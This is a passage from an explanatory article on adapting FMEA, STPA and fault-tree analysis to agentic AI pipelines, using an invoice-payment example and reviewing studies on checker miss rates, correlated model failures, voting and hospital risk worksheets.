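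*q* · exp(−*V* / *κ*) = *κ* / (*c* − *R*)

The left side is the share of all drafts that contain an error the reviewer misses. The right side doesn't contain *q*, so that share is the same however good the agent is, as long as the agent makes errors often enough to be worth checking.

With Lijo's example values of *κ* = 5, *c* = 600 and *R* = 10, a reviewer whose agent makes errors in 10% of drafts checks each draft for 12 minutes and misses about 8% of the errors. With a better agent that makes errors in 1.5% of drafts, the reviewer checks for 3 minutes and misses 56%. Either way, 0.85% of drafts get through with an error. On the TG-100 scale, O falls from 10 to 8 and D rises from 7 to 10, so the RPN goes up. A team that changed only O would report an improvement that didn't exist, although the reviewer would save nine minutes per draft.

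The formula assumes the reviewer knows the true error rate. Lijo tested the effect of giving a reviewer the wrong rate, using a model to check briefs with nine figures each. When the prompt gave an error rate ten times lower than the true one, the model checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when the prompt gave the true rate. The test used one model with explicit costs in its prompt, so it is weak evidence about people. Still, a team that upgrades its agent should measure detection again, even if the checker hasn't changed.

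### An audit pipeline in which planted errors disappeared

Planted errors can also fail to measure the checker at all, as happened when Boston and colleagues tested monitors on their early-stage audit system. They generated a bundle of ten financial documents for each of 120 invented companies. The system processed a clean version of every bundle and, for 100 of them, a second version with one planted error, for a total of 220 runs. The errors were wrong totals, unit prices, quantities, supplier details or dates, at four levels of difficulty.

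Eight monitors then examined the run records. Some applied fixed rules, and others looked for documents or runs that differed from the rest. Their 10,453 findings looked the same whether or not a run contained a planted error. The system treated every document as an invoice, and the stage meant to compare documents received nothing to compare. These defects set off the monitors in every run and hid any effect of the planted errors. The researchers had expected variation between runs to reveal the errors, but report that it did not.

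Taken literally, the test gives D = 10 for every planted error. But it doesn't show how well the same monitors would work in a pipeline whose stages were properly connected. The invoice team can avoid this problem by first looking at the checker's results on unaltered invoices. If the checker flags most of them, or gives the same answer to everything, the team should repair the pipeline before planting any errors.

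Boston and colleagues also used a version of FMEA to decide which findings people should look at. They define risk by severity, probability and exposure, which replaces detection and means how much of the system a failure affects and for how long. Leaving out detection is reasonable for sorting findings, because a monitor has already detected each one, but the method is unsuitable for judging the monitors, because the ranking omits any failure they all miss.

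In the experiment, severity alone decided where a finding went. The method sent 243 critical findings to people and 10,210 less severe ones to automatic tracking, which cut the number for human review by a factor of 43. However, 220 of the 243 came from a single monitor reacting to hidden files that the test software had wrongly counted as documents. The researchers disclose this and point out that the reduction would be even larger without those 220. A shorter list is an improvement only if it still includes the important failures, and the experiment couldn't test that because the planted errors left no recognizable trace.

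The documents were synthetic, and the results come from one system with two known defects. Most of the researchers work at Reins AI, which sells services of this kind, so they have a financial interest in advising people to install monitoring early. The null result is more convincing because it runs against that interest.

### Scoring monitoring in use

SAE International's vehicle standard, J1739, includes a supplement called FMEA-MSR ("monitoring and system response") for failures that happen while the car is in use. In a design FMEA, the detection score rates how likely engineers are to find a weakness in testing before the car goes on sale. FMEA-MSR replaces detection with monitoring, which is how reliably the car or its driver detects a fault and responds in time. It also replaces occurrence with frequency, which is how often the fault arises while people drive the car. If the power steering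 develops a fault, for example, the electronics might switch off the assistance and warn the driver. The worksheet records both the original effect and the milder one that remains after the response.

This suits an agentic pipeline better than a design FMEA does, because the agent makes its errors in use and the safeguards have to work within the same run. It also makes the team write down what happens after a check succeeds. In row C, the payment software detects that the bank account doesn't match and holds the payment. The hold changes the effect from a theft (severity 9) to a late payment (severity 2), but only if it comes before 6 p.m., when the bank sends the money.

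The variant has limits. A car can often recognize a faulty sensor because its signal is missing or impossible, while a misread amount looks like any other amount. A car can also usually fall back on a safe state, such as driving slowly with a warning light on, but an agent that stops after canceling an old order and before placing the new one leaves the company with neither. Scoring "monitoring" instead of "detection" also doesn't supply any numbers. A checker that misses a quarter of the errors in row A deserves a poor monitoring score for the same reason it deserves D = 10.

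### Before or after the money leaves

The time limit in FMEA-MSR is useful for any pipeline that takes actions nobody can undo. A check counts toward the detection score only if it works before such an action. If the list of double payments appeared at 7 p.m. instead of 5 p.m., it would be just as accurate, but row D's detection score would rise from 3 to 10. The monitors in the audit experiment also ran after the fact. They could help engineers repair the system, and so lower O for later runs, but they could not have stopped a payment.

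Finding an error afterwards can still reduce the harm. If suppliers return most double payments, the team should include that in the severity score or the cost per failure, and not count it again as detection. Repair is also a step that can go wrong. *SecondChance* (2026), a test of how agents recover from their own errors, asks reviewers whether the agent restored the correct values, told the user about the error before correcting it, and made any other change without the user's agreement. If an agent tries to reverse a double payment by canceling both payments, that failure would need its own row in the worksheet.

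A company can also move the deadline by holding every first payment to a new bank account for two days. This gives the supplier time to answer a call and the buyer two more chances to read the daily list. More of the checks then take place while the company can still cancel the payment, although the checks themselves are no better.

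## What does the analysis overlook when failures combine or no part fails?

The extra checks that fit into a two-day hold help only if they don't all miss the same payments. An FMEA worksheet rarely shows whether they do, because each row covers one failure mode with one cause. Failures can coincide more often than you would expect from their separate rates, and a pipeline can do harm even when every part works as intended.

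### Long chains of steps

Suppose a pipeline has 20 steps, each step is right 99% of the time, and the steps fail independently. The chance that all 20 are right is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, so almost one run in five contains an error. The team could easily overlook this because the worksheet lists the steps in 20 separate rows, each with O = 7.

The same formula gives the number of steps a model can take before its chance of an error-free run falls to *s*, if each step is right with probability *p*. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, write it as

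*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*

If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the chance of an error-free run falls to half after 69 steps. At 99.9%, the same drop takes 693 steps, so a small improvement per step makes a large difference in a long pipeline.

The formula assumes that steps fail independently, that their error rate stays constant, and that nothing corrects an error. Independence matters least here. If twenty steps each fail in 1% of runs, they spoil at most 20% of runs, when no two errors occur in the same run, and at least 1%, when all the errors occur in the same runs. The success rate is therefore between 80% and 99%, and the formula's 82% is close to the bottom of that range.

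The success rate can be much lower if later steps are less than 99% reliable. If the error rate rises evenly from 1% at the first step to 3% at the twentieth, the success rate is 67%, compared with 82% if it stays at 1%. Sinha and colleagues had models look up numbers in a list and keep a running total, a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. Most of the models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. Accuracy fell as the conversation grew, even when the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with correct ones, and it fell further when they inserted wrong ones. Models that reason in text before answering did not become less accurate after earlier mistakes.

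Errors can also spread from one run to the next through memory. If the matching agent stores a superseded order, every later invoice for that order starts with a mistake, and a test with a clean memory would not reveal it.

Recovery makes the true figure better. If later steps repair half of all errors, the 82% rises to 90%. Whether they can do so depends on what they see, as Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, showed with arithmetic problems. Four agents worked on each problem in turn, and the researchers planted a wrong intermediate result in the first agent's output. When each later agent saw only the previous agent's message, three of the four models tested kept 23% to 37% of the accuracy they had without the fault. When the later agents also saw the original problem, those models kept about 70%. (The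 fourth model did so badly without the fault that the fault made no measurable difference.)

On the main model, showing the problem only to the agent right after the fault produced all of this benefit. Adding an inspector that could not see the problem changed no answers on two of the models. These were small open models with reasoning switched off, so stronger ones may recover more. But no model can recover a figure that is missing from its input, so the approval agent should receive the invoice as well as the extraction agent's record.

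A check at the end of the chain may come too late. In *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026), 60.7% of invented statements survived a pipeline without checks, and 58.4% survived one with a check at the end. By then, earlier agents had rewritten the text and removed the information needed to verify the statements. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traces 95 failed runs and finds a median of five recorded hops between an error and its symptom. A team filling in the effects column therefore has to follow an error well beyond the next step.

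### Checkers that miss the same errors

Dependence between failures hardly changes the estimate for a chain of reliable steps, but it can change the estimate for a set of safeguards severalfold. Suppose the company adds a second checker model for misread amounts (row A), and each checker misses 25% of them. If the misses are independent, 25% × 25%, or about 6%, get past both. If the second checker misses 60% of what the first one missed, 25% × 60%, or 15%, get past both.

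| Checkers in row A | Errors that get through | D | RPN | Wrong payments a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 25% | 10 | 360 | 45 |
| Two, independent | 6% | 6 | 216 | 11 |
| Two, second misses 60% of the first's misses | 15% | 8 | 288 | 27 |
| Two with identical blind spots | 25% | 10 | 360 | 45 |

To find out which of the last three lines applies, the team has to give both checkers the same 200 planted errors and count how many both miss. Testing each checker separately isn't enough. If each misses 50 errors, including 30 that both miss, the joint miss rate is 15%, with an interval from about 10% to 21%.

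Checkers miss the same errors when they share a model, a prompt or an outdated document. Reliability engineers call this common-cause failure, where several parts fail together for one reason.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) measured it in pairs of agents. The first agent was always the model Mistral Small, and the second worked from its output. Each type of pair carried out 6,000 tasks, and fixed rules, not a model, scored the results.

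| Second agent | First fails | Second fails | Both would fail if independent | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 39% | 37% | 15% | 36% |
| Different model, same company | 39% | 51% | 20% | 38% |
| Different company | 38% | 37% | 14% | 33% |

When at least one of the two identical agents failed, both failed 90% of the time. The researchers found the same pattern in two arrangements where the agents never saw each other's work, so bad input from the first agent could be only part of the reason. Giving the agents different models weakened the association significantly, but choosing models from different companies made no consistent further difference. Even then, both agents failed together more than twice as often as they would have if their failures were independent. Some tasks are probably hard for every model, which would make failures coincide regardless of what the agents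 have in common.

These agents failed far more often than any company would accept for its invoices, so the percentages don't apply there. The results still show that a company shouldn't multiply miss rates without testing the checkers together. Pan and colleagues cite them as a reason not to multiply the reliabilities of agents. The size of the error depends on what the company is calculating. For a task that needs both identical agents to succeed, multiplication predicts a 38% success rate, but the actual rate was 60%.

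A company can also calculate limits without assuming anything about dependence, as with the 20 steps, but for unreliable agents those limits are too wide to be useful. Four agents that each succeed 75% of the time could all succeed together in anywhere from 0% to 75% of runs. Bhardwaj and colleagues narrow the range by counting how often pairs and groups of three succeed together. For four agents on 717 tasks, their method gave a lower bound of 41% on the joint success rate, with 95% confidence, and the observed rate was 53%.

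### Majority votes

Voting among several models has the same weakness, because a wrong answer they share can win. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Unlike the figure in the checker example, this 60% describes which wrong answer the models give, not how often they are wrong together.

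*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

A vote among models cannot produce the right answer when every model is wrong. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, and all 67 failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%). The correlations between pairs of models predicted that all of them would fail on only about 2%. A team that plans to use five checkers should therefore test all five together, since tests of pairs can underestimate how often all five fail at once.

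The software that combines several models' answers can fail too. In *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026), three models read official web pages about nine chemicals and listed the hazard statements, about ten times per chemical. The best model made no errors in 90 runs, the middle one made 7 in 87, and the weakest made 30 in 90. The majority vote was wrong once, so it protected well against the weakest model's errors but did not beat the best model. The error occurred when a server fault removed one model's answer, so the other two had to agree, and one of them left out a statement.

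Their formula for the whole system is

*P*(failure) = *v* + (1 − *v*) × *m*

where *v* is the chance that the voting software fails and *m* is the chance that at least two of the three models fail. However many models the company adds, the system fails at least as often as the voting software. If that software failed 5% of the time, the vote would lose most of its advantage over the middle model. It needs its own rows in the worksheet, including one for what it does when an answer is missing.

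Pan and colleagues recommend asking whether each added agent contributes independent evidence. For row A, another model that reads the same invoice would add little. A rule that multiplies the quantity in the goods receipt by the price in the order would catch many misread amounts without reading the invoice. The rule would fail if the order were superseded, but that is unlikely to coincide with an unusual number format.

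### Fault trees

A fault tree, the kind of diagram that Mercolli and colleagues used for their imaging model, shows combinations that separate rows hide. Two kinds of gate join the harmful outcome at the top to the causes below it. An AND gate means that all the events below it have to happen, and an OR gate means that one is enough. The probabilities are

*P*(A and B) = *P*(A) × *P*(B, given A)

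*P*(A or B) = *P*(A) + *P*(B) − *P*(A and B)

A double payment leaves the bank (row D) only if the agent sends a second payment and nobody cancels it by 6 p.m. Nobody cancels it if the list of double payments is wrong or late, or if the staff don't act on it. Before the company had its payment key, the team estimated that the agent sent 60 second payments a year and that one in 200 of them was missed, which works out to about one double payment every three years.

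The words "given A" are easy to overlook. The team based its figure of one in 200 on ordinary days, but second payments follow timeouts, which don't happen on ordinary days. Suppose the payment tool and the list run on the same server, and one second payment in ten happens during a fault that also delays the list until after 6 p.m. About six double payments a year would then get through. The detection score should be 7 instead of 3, which raises the RPN from 84 to 196. In a fault tree, the server appears under both inputs to the AND gate, where an analyst is much more likely to notice it.

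Each harmful outcome needs its own tree, and the tree contains only events that somebody has thought of.

### From a failure path to a risk score

Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, try to turn a whole sequence of failures into one number for the risk that remains after safeguards. The analyst describes the sequence as a path through seven layers, such as data, computation and timing. In their banking example, a corrupted record enters a loan application, affects the agent's decision, meets a delayed review and reaches the bank's customers or records. The score for a path is

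*R* = (*F* × *R*ᵢ × *E* × *S* × *A*) / *K*

The numerator is the product of how often the threat occurs, how easily it can reach the system, how easily it can exploit the system, how severe the outcome is and how far the damage spreads. *K* is the chance of a catastrophe without the safeguards divided by the chance with them.

This definition of *K* is sensible because it measures how much a safeguard changes a probability, which a team could in principle test. In the banking example, *K* is 1.34, so the safeguards prevent about a quarter of the catastrophes. The other factors are more doubtful. The final scores are 966,412 for the banking example and 2,563,283 for a warehouse robot, but both depend on default values that experts assigned. Karim and colleagues say the scores have no monetary or physical unit and are only for comparison. The banking simulation also covers only three quarters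 of a second, while a delayed loan review might take days.

The method doesn't yet handle failures that coincide. It treats the factors in the numerator as independent and follows one path at a time, so it doesn't cover safeguards that several agents share. A company that has measured these factors could instead calculate its expected loss in dollars, which would be easier to check against its accounts.

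### A tax number that nobody checks

Fault trees and path scores still start from the failure of a part. Suppose the invoice company can reclaim the tax on a purchase only if the supplier's tax number is valid. One developer writes a prompt telling the extraction agent to copy the tax number and leave verification to the matching agent. Another writes a prompt telling the matching agent to treat the supplier details it receives as verified. Both agents follow their instructions and pass all their tests, but nobody checks that the number is valid.

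This is a hazard, a state of the system that can lead to harm even if no part has failed. Neither agent has the job of checking the number, so neither can fail at it, and a team that goes through the process map step by step won't add a row for it. The closest entry in the Gradient Institute's list is an agent that doesn't account for what other agents know or do, but a team would have to suspect the gap already to connect it to that entry.

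### STPA, step by step

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) identifies unsafe control actions and interactions instead of failed parts. It grew out of an accident model that safety engineer Nancy Leveson proposed in the early 2000s, which treats safety as a property of the whole system. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) describes four steps, which the table applies to the tax number.

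| Step | What the analyst asks | Tax number |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Losses and hazards | What could people lose, and which states of the system could lead to that? | Loss: tax that the company can't reclaim. Hazard: the company claims tax on an invoice with an unverified number. |
| 2. Control structure | Who or what controls each process, by which actions and with what feedback? | The approval agent controls the payment and the tax claim by releasing the invoice. Its feedback is the record from the other agents. |
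| 3. Unsafe control actions | In which circumstances would each action, or its absence, lead to a hazard? | The approval agent releases an invoice when nobody has verified the tax number. |
| 4. Loss scenarios | Why might that happen? | The record contains a tax number, and the approval agent treats it as verified. |

In step 2, every controller has a way of making decisions and a process model, which is its picture of what it controls. The approval agent's process model is wrong because the agent cannot distinguish a copied number from a verified one. The analyst can see this from the diagram, which has no arrow returning the result of a check to the agent.

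In step 3, the analyst considers four ways each action could be unsafe: leaving it out, taking it, taking it too early, too late or in the wrong order, and stopping it too soon or continuing it too long. If the approval agent fails to release a correct invoice, the supplier is paid late. If it releases an invoice before a lookup has finished, the number is still unverified. The fourth way doesn't apply because releasing an invoice takes only a moment.

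Step 4 can reveal more than one explanation. An agent might also have looked up the number while the tax register was offline, then carried on without a result. Or the company might have checked the number when the supplier first registered, and the tax office might have canceled it since. One safety requirement covers all these cases: the payment software must not release an invoice without a current result from the register. The company can write this rule in ordinary code, so it no longer matters which agent was supposed to do the check.

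STPA revealed the gap because the analyst started with the lost tax and asked who prevents it. But STPA would have missed the hazard too if nobody had known the tax rule and listed the loss in step 1.

### Could FMEA have found it?

A defender of FMEA can reply that a process FMEA may include any step the team chooses, including handoffs and checks. The team could list "verify the tax number" as a step, with "not done" as the failure mode and "each prompt leaves it to the other agent" as the cause. AI-FMEA, from Pan and colleagues, already has a row for information that gets lost between agents.

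The reply is correct about the worksheet. If ten invoices a month have an invalid tax number, the new row gets O = 5. It also gets S = 6, the same as for a wrong amount, and D = 10 because nobody checks, so its RPN is 300. Only row A, with a measured score of 360, ranks higher. STPA would not have produced this ranking, because it doesn't estimate how likely a hazard is.

The team can easily miss the need for this row, because a map of what the pipeline does won't show a tax check that the pipeline doesn't do. The team would find the gap only if it mapped what the process has to achieve, which is close to the first step of STPA. It can borrow that step for its FMEA by first listing the possible losses and then asking which pipeline step prevents each one.

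### How the two methods compare in practice

Researchers have not yet shown whether FMEA or STPA finds more hazards in AI systems. For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners from six companies who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The interviewer explained each method in about five minutes, using a car tire as the example for FMEA and a surgical technique for STPA, and then discussed it with the practitioner for about ten.

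The practitioners thought that both methods would bring useful structure to their work, and many already knew exercises like FMEA. However, they said that FMEA offers no systematic way to think about how people and a model interact, and that a model is hard to divide into functions. They also doubted that they could list every failure mode. One researcher said that, for social risks in general, nobody can tell whether the likelihood is 10% or 90%. This is a serious problem for FMEA because it scores occurrence.

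They liked that STPA starts with the people affected and what those people value, and that it maps the connections between systems. But they expected it to need more training and more coordination between teams, and they wanted concrete evidence that it works before trying it. One product manager said both methods would require companies to hire "an entirely new type of person".

None of the 30 interviewees had expertise in safety engineering, so the interviews are evidence of how easily companies might adopt the methods, not of how well the methods work. The paper describes the detection score as running from least to most likely to be detected, which is the reverse of the usual scale. Anyone who followed that description would give the highest RPNs to the failures that are easiest to catch.

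Rismani, Delos Santos and Moon (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, then applied both methods to text-to-image models. They analyzed how data is processed, how the model is combined with other models in a product, and how the product is used. They found functional, social and ethical problems by examining how the models, users and development teams affect each other. They concluded that analysts should look beyond the model, especially when they know little about it. This supports using a process FMEA as much as STPA, since both can cover the work around a model.

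### PHASE, and what STPA costs

*From Silos to Systems* also presents PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), an adaptation of STPA for people without training in system safety. Rismani and colleagues developed it by analyzing three systems:

- a Dutch model that warns doctors of blood poisoning in premature babies
- a Canadian system that learns how much insulin to give a patient with diabetes
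- text-to-image tools that artists use to plan videos

They drew three control diagrams for each system, covering its development as well as its use. The steps of STPA needed only small changes, mainly a wider range of losses that included privacy, creativity and a doctor's reputation as well as injury and death.

They found three main types of unsafe control action. A part can malfunction, as when a pump releases too little insulin. Someone can make a poor decision, such as setting a safety filter's threshold badly. Or people can fail to coordinate, as when developers receive the wrong safety requirements. An FMEA would probably find the faulty pump but could easily miss the poor coordination. Missing feedback between teams was a common scenario in all three systems. For example, developers might train a model on data that another team collected earlier and never hear from that team. The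 two developers who wrote conflicting prompts for the tax number had the same problem.

None of the three systems was an agentic pipeline, and STPA may fit such pipelines less well. It describes every relationship as control and feedback, which Rismani and colleagues acknowledge poorly describes people making decisions together. The same problem arises when agents negotiate as equals. The tax example avoids it only because a single agent releases the invoice.

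PHASE still takes time and expertise. For the text-to-image tools alone, the lead researcher conducted eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people. The analysis also produces a long list without priorities. If the invoice pipeline has ten control actions, the four questions in step 3 produce 40 entries before anyone considers the circumstances in which each action could be unsafe.

A small company could start with the actions that are hardest to undo, which here are paying a supplier, claiming tax and changing a supplier's bank details. That leaves 12 questions for a first session. The team can then add each hazard it finds as a row in the FMEA worksheet and score it with the rest.

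## What hazards have analysis teams missed in practice?

Even a worksheet that combines FMEA and STPA can omit a hazard that nobody on the team thought of, and the team usually finds out only when something goes wrong. The most direct evidence of such gaps comes from hospitals that compared a finished worksheet with their own incident reports. The developers of one AI tool have also analyzed it three times, and comparing those analyses shows what each new one added.

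### Worksheets and incident reports

After two hospital teams had separately analyzed the use of two antibiotics, Shebl and colleagues searched three years of incident reports from the same hospitals. Of the 22 incidents within the scope of the analysis, nine were of a type the teams had not listed. Seven of these were missed doses, the most commonly reported failure with these drugs. The other two were prescriptions for the wrong route of administration.

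The teams had understood the process correctly. A researcher who shadowed pharmacists for two weeks and watched nurses prepare and give the drugs saw the same main steps that the teams had mapped. Giving the dose was one of those steps, but neither worksheet had a row for failing to give it. The guide word "missing" in the ML FMEA or STPA's question about leaving an action out would probably have prompted the teams to add one. The teams, which met in 2009, could also have read the incident reports, which dated from January 2006 to January 2009.

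Two radiotherapy departments made similar comparisons. Gilmore and Rowbottom (2021), in *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, compared 36 failure modes in lung cancer treatment with two years of incidents at a British center. Kornek, Lotter and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops*, gave staff at a German hospital an online form that listed 23 known failure modes and let them report anything else as a new issue. Staff sent in 304 reports over 15 months, and 133 were relevant to the worksheet.

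| Study | Incidents compared | Not on the worksheet | Failure modes that were missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shebl and colleagues | 22 | 9 (41%) | 2 |
| Gilmore and Rowbottom | 38 | 13 (34%) | 4 added afterwards |
| Kornek and colleagues | 133 | 42 (32%) | 16 added afterwards |

A worksheet that lacks only a few rows can therefore fail to cover a third of incidents. The missing rows can be important. Kornek and colleagues scored their 16 new failure modes and found that the RPNs did not differ significantly from those of the original 23. The highest RPN, 320, was for a clerk mistyping a returning patient's details and creating a second record for someone who has already had radiotherapy.

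These percentages are rough. With only 22 incidents, the 95% interval for the first percentage runs from about 21% to 64%. They also depend on how vaguely a team writes its rows. Gilmore and Rowbottom's worksheet has a single row for a planner who produces a treatment plan that the machine can't deliver. That row covers every mistake that could lead to such a plan, including ones nobody on the team had thought of. A worksheet with five very vague rows might "predict" every incident without being useful to anyone.

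Incident reports are selective because staff report only what they notice and think is worth the time. A missed dose is probably easier to notice than a blood test taken at the wrong hour. The failures that should get the worst detection scores are the least likely to appear in an incident database, so incident reports are a poor test of whether a team has found them. Kornek and colleagues received no reports for 12 of their 23 original failure modes. They did not treat this as evidence that those failures never happen, and their method allows reports to raise an occurrence score but never to lower it.

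Under-reporting may also explain why the antibiotic teams' scores did not match the database. The teams expected most failures to happen at least once a month, while the staff who reported similar incidents expected them about once a year. The teams gave most failures a severity of 5 to 7, but the reports recorded no harm or minor harm. Part of the severity gap comes from the method, because FMEA scores the effect of an undetected failure, while a report describes what happened to the patient.

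Shebl and colleagues also asked 56 other staff to review the finished analysis. Only three replied, too few to measure anything, but one of them, a senior doctor, pointed out that the teams had left out checking for allergies and recording the patient's weight and age.

### Two groups in one clinic

Another test is to have two groups analyze the same process. *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) describes such a test at a London service where pharmacists monitor patients who take the blood thinner warfarin. Each group had three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer. Both groups worked on the same day, with the same facilitators and the same map of the process. One group spent six hours, including lunch, on a healthcare version of FMEA. The other spent two hours on a structured "what if" technique, in which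 the facilitators ask what would happen if each step went wrong.

| | FMEA group | What-if group |
|---|---|---|
| Risks listed | 72 | 61 |
| Also on the other list | 16 | 17 |
| Partly on the other list | 14 | 11 |
| Not on the other list | 42 | 33 |

(The 16 and 17 differ because one group sometimes split a risk that the other listed once.)

More than half of the risks on each list were missing from the other, including serious ones. The FMEA group gave the highest rating to 12 of the risks it wanted to pursue. None of these 12 had a full match on the other list, and seven had no match at all, including the risk that patients who miss an appointment drop out of the schedule.

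The experiment can't show whether the methods, the time or the people caused the difference. The people alone could explain it, since Shebl and colleagues' two teams used the same method and still shared only about a third of their failure modes. The clinic's two groups also started from the same map, an advantage most teams lack.

### Three analyses of one AI tool

The Radiation Planning Assistant is a web-based AI tool that the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas developed for clinics with few specialists. A doctor enters the prescription and staff upload a scan. The software then outlines the organs and the area to treat, designs the radiation beams, and returns a plan for review. If the doctor approves the plan, the clinic loads it into its own system and runs its usual checks.

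*A risk assessment of automated treatment planning and recommendations for clinical deployment* (2019) covers one type of treatment for cervical cancer. Nealon, Balter and colleagues then analyzed the whole tool, reporting the work in *Curbing the Errors From Automated Tools Based On An FMEA* (2021) and publishing it in full as *Using Failure Mode and Effects Analysis to Evaluate Risk* (2022). In the third analysis, *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2026), Nair, Court and colleagues asked language models to suggest failures the experts had overlooked.

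| Analysis | Who listed the failures | Failure modes | Highest RPN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Three physicists | 68 | 504 |
| 2021 | Physicists, therapists, treatment planners, doctors, developers and quality staff | 290, of which 126 were specific to the tool | 486 |
| 2026 | Four language models, with experts choosing among their suggestions | 79 more | 360 |

The second analysis covered far more of the tool's work, so the increase from 68 to 290 failure modes doesn't mean that the physicists had missed 222. It also took much more work, with twenty 90-minute meetings. Of the 290 failure modes, 164 were common in radiotherapy planned by hand. Of the other 126, the ten with the highest RPNs came from automation bias, user mistakes and software errors. The team changed the user interface and the training, and judged that these changes reduced the highest RPN from 486 to 288.

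### How many of the models' suggestions were new?

Nair and colleagues' team consisted of physicists, software developers and quality engineers, all with at least three years' experience of the tool. Each chose a model (ChatGPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro or one of two models with downloadable weights) and questioned it in their own way. For example, one gave it the user manual, and others asked about particular risks such as data handling. Together they collected 190 suggestions. They rejected 44 as too vague, implausible or irrelevant, and 67 as duplicates of each other, which left 79.

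The researchers say they also removed suggestions already present in the earlier analyses, but they don't say how many. The published counts add up without a separate figure for these repeats (190 − 44 − 67 = 79), so the team either removed them before counting the 190 or counted them among the duplicates. Readers therefore can't tell from the paper what share of the models' output was new.

The highest-ranked suggestions can at least be compared with earlier entries.

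| Suggestion | Experts' RPN | Closest earlier entry |
|---|---|---|
| Quality check bypassed | 360 | No comprehensive review by the doctor (2019); necessary physics checks not performed (2022) |
| Responsibility silently deferred to others | 256 | The same two |
| No one designated to validate the outlines | 192 | No close match among the top entries |
| Biased output for specific ethnic groups | 105 | No close match among the top entries |
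| Wrong user permissions | 90 | Order approved by staff without the correct rights (2019) |
| Someone other than an oncologist accepts the prescription | 90 | The same |

The last two are old hazards in new words. The 2019 analysis even gave its version a higher RPN, 180.

The top three all concern who is responsible for checking. Nair and colleagues acknowledge that the first resembles the 2022 entry, but argue that its cause is different. The 2022 entry lists automation bias as the cause, whereas in theirs the user assumes that the software or a colleague has already done the check. Assuming that the software has done it is very close to automation bias, so that half of their description differs little from the 2022 entry.

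The models' suggestion that a reviewer may assume a colleague has done the check is more useful. If the software refused to release a plan until a named physicist and a named doctor had signed for their checks, it would stop a plan that nobody had reviewed because each person left it to the other. It wouldn't stop a doctor from signing without looking. These are two different failures by Li and colleagues' test of whether one mechanism would stop both. The 2019 worksheet had put them in one row, with "human error" as the cause. The models' suggestions separated a cause that needs its own remedy, although they didn't reveal a new kind of harm.

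The problem of who checks the outlines had also come up outside the worksheets, three years before a language model suggested it. *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools* (Nealon, Douglas and colleagues, 2023) describes a test in which developers asked physicists to approve outlines with several slices deleted. None of the physicists who took the final version of the test noticed. They said they were not used to being responsible for reviewing outlines. The developers decided not to count the physicists' approval as a quality check and to require a thorough review by the doctor.

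### Scores from models, scores from experts

The models also scored their suggestions on the TG-100 scales, and the experts scored them again without looking at the models' scores.

| Average of 79 failure modes | Models | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 7.3 | 4.1 |
| Occurrence | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Detection | 5.4 | 2.8 |
| RPN | 110 | 36 |

Some of the gap comes from the way the team merged duplicates. When two models suggested the same failure, the team kept the higher RPN, which raised the models' average. The models also ranked the failures differently from the experts. Nair and colleagues report a concordance index of 0.53, which means that for two failures picked at random, models and experts agreed on the riskier one about 53% of the time. Chance would give 50%. Dividing all the models' scores by three would not change their order, so it would not make them useful for ranking.

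The experts' scores may also be wrong. An average detection score of 2.8 implies that fewer than one failure in 200 goes unnoticed. A 2023 test by Nealon and colleagues gives a reason to doubt such figures. In the FMEA, choosing the wrong lymph nodes for a head and neck patient scored S = 5, O = 4 and D = 2, for an RPN of 40. A D of 2 means that 0.2% of these errors go unnoticed. When the developers planted the error in an order form, two of the first four trainee doctors approved it. With D = 10, the RPN would be 200, above the 125 at which the team acted.

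The comparison isn't entirely fair, because later checks might still catch the error and four trainees are a tiny sample. But it shows that a team can list a hazard and still give it too little attention. The trainees said the form was so condensed that mistakes were easy to overlook, so the developers rearranged it, and five new trainees caught every planted error.

Nair and colleagues presented the ten highest-ranked suggestions to two groups of users in South Africa. Both groups accepted that the three failures about responsibility could happen, but said their clinics guard against them by making physicists responsible for the checks and having an oncologist do a final review. They agreed that believing the tool "has already checked everything" could make people complacent if nobody had assigned the tasks clearly. They thought the wrong person was unlikely to approve a prescription, because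 the tool has well-defined roles.

The users were more worried about some failures that the experts had ranked lower. They said the tool can perform poorly on complicated head and neck cases and on patients who have had surgery, and that someone could easily export the wrong version of a plan. That export error had an RPN of only 72. The users had not encountered most of the ten failures. Several of the paper's authors work at South African hospitals, so this feedback may not be fully independent.

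Language models are therefore useful for suggesting failures to consider, like a list of guide words that adapts to the process. However, experts have to spend time sorting the output, since only 3 of the 190 suggestions ended up above the action threshold. They can also reject good ideas. The team dismissed "hesitation to raise concerns or ask questions" as not meaningful. The suggestion is vague, but a junior therapist could realistically notice a wrong outline and not dare to mention it, and that failure is closely related to the three at the top of the list.

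A stronger test would give a model the process map and check whether it lists the incidents that later happened. The 79 suggestions were not compared with later incidents, so they show that models can lengthen a list, but not that they find the failures that matter.

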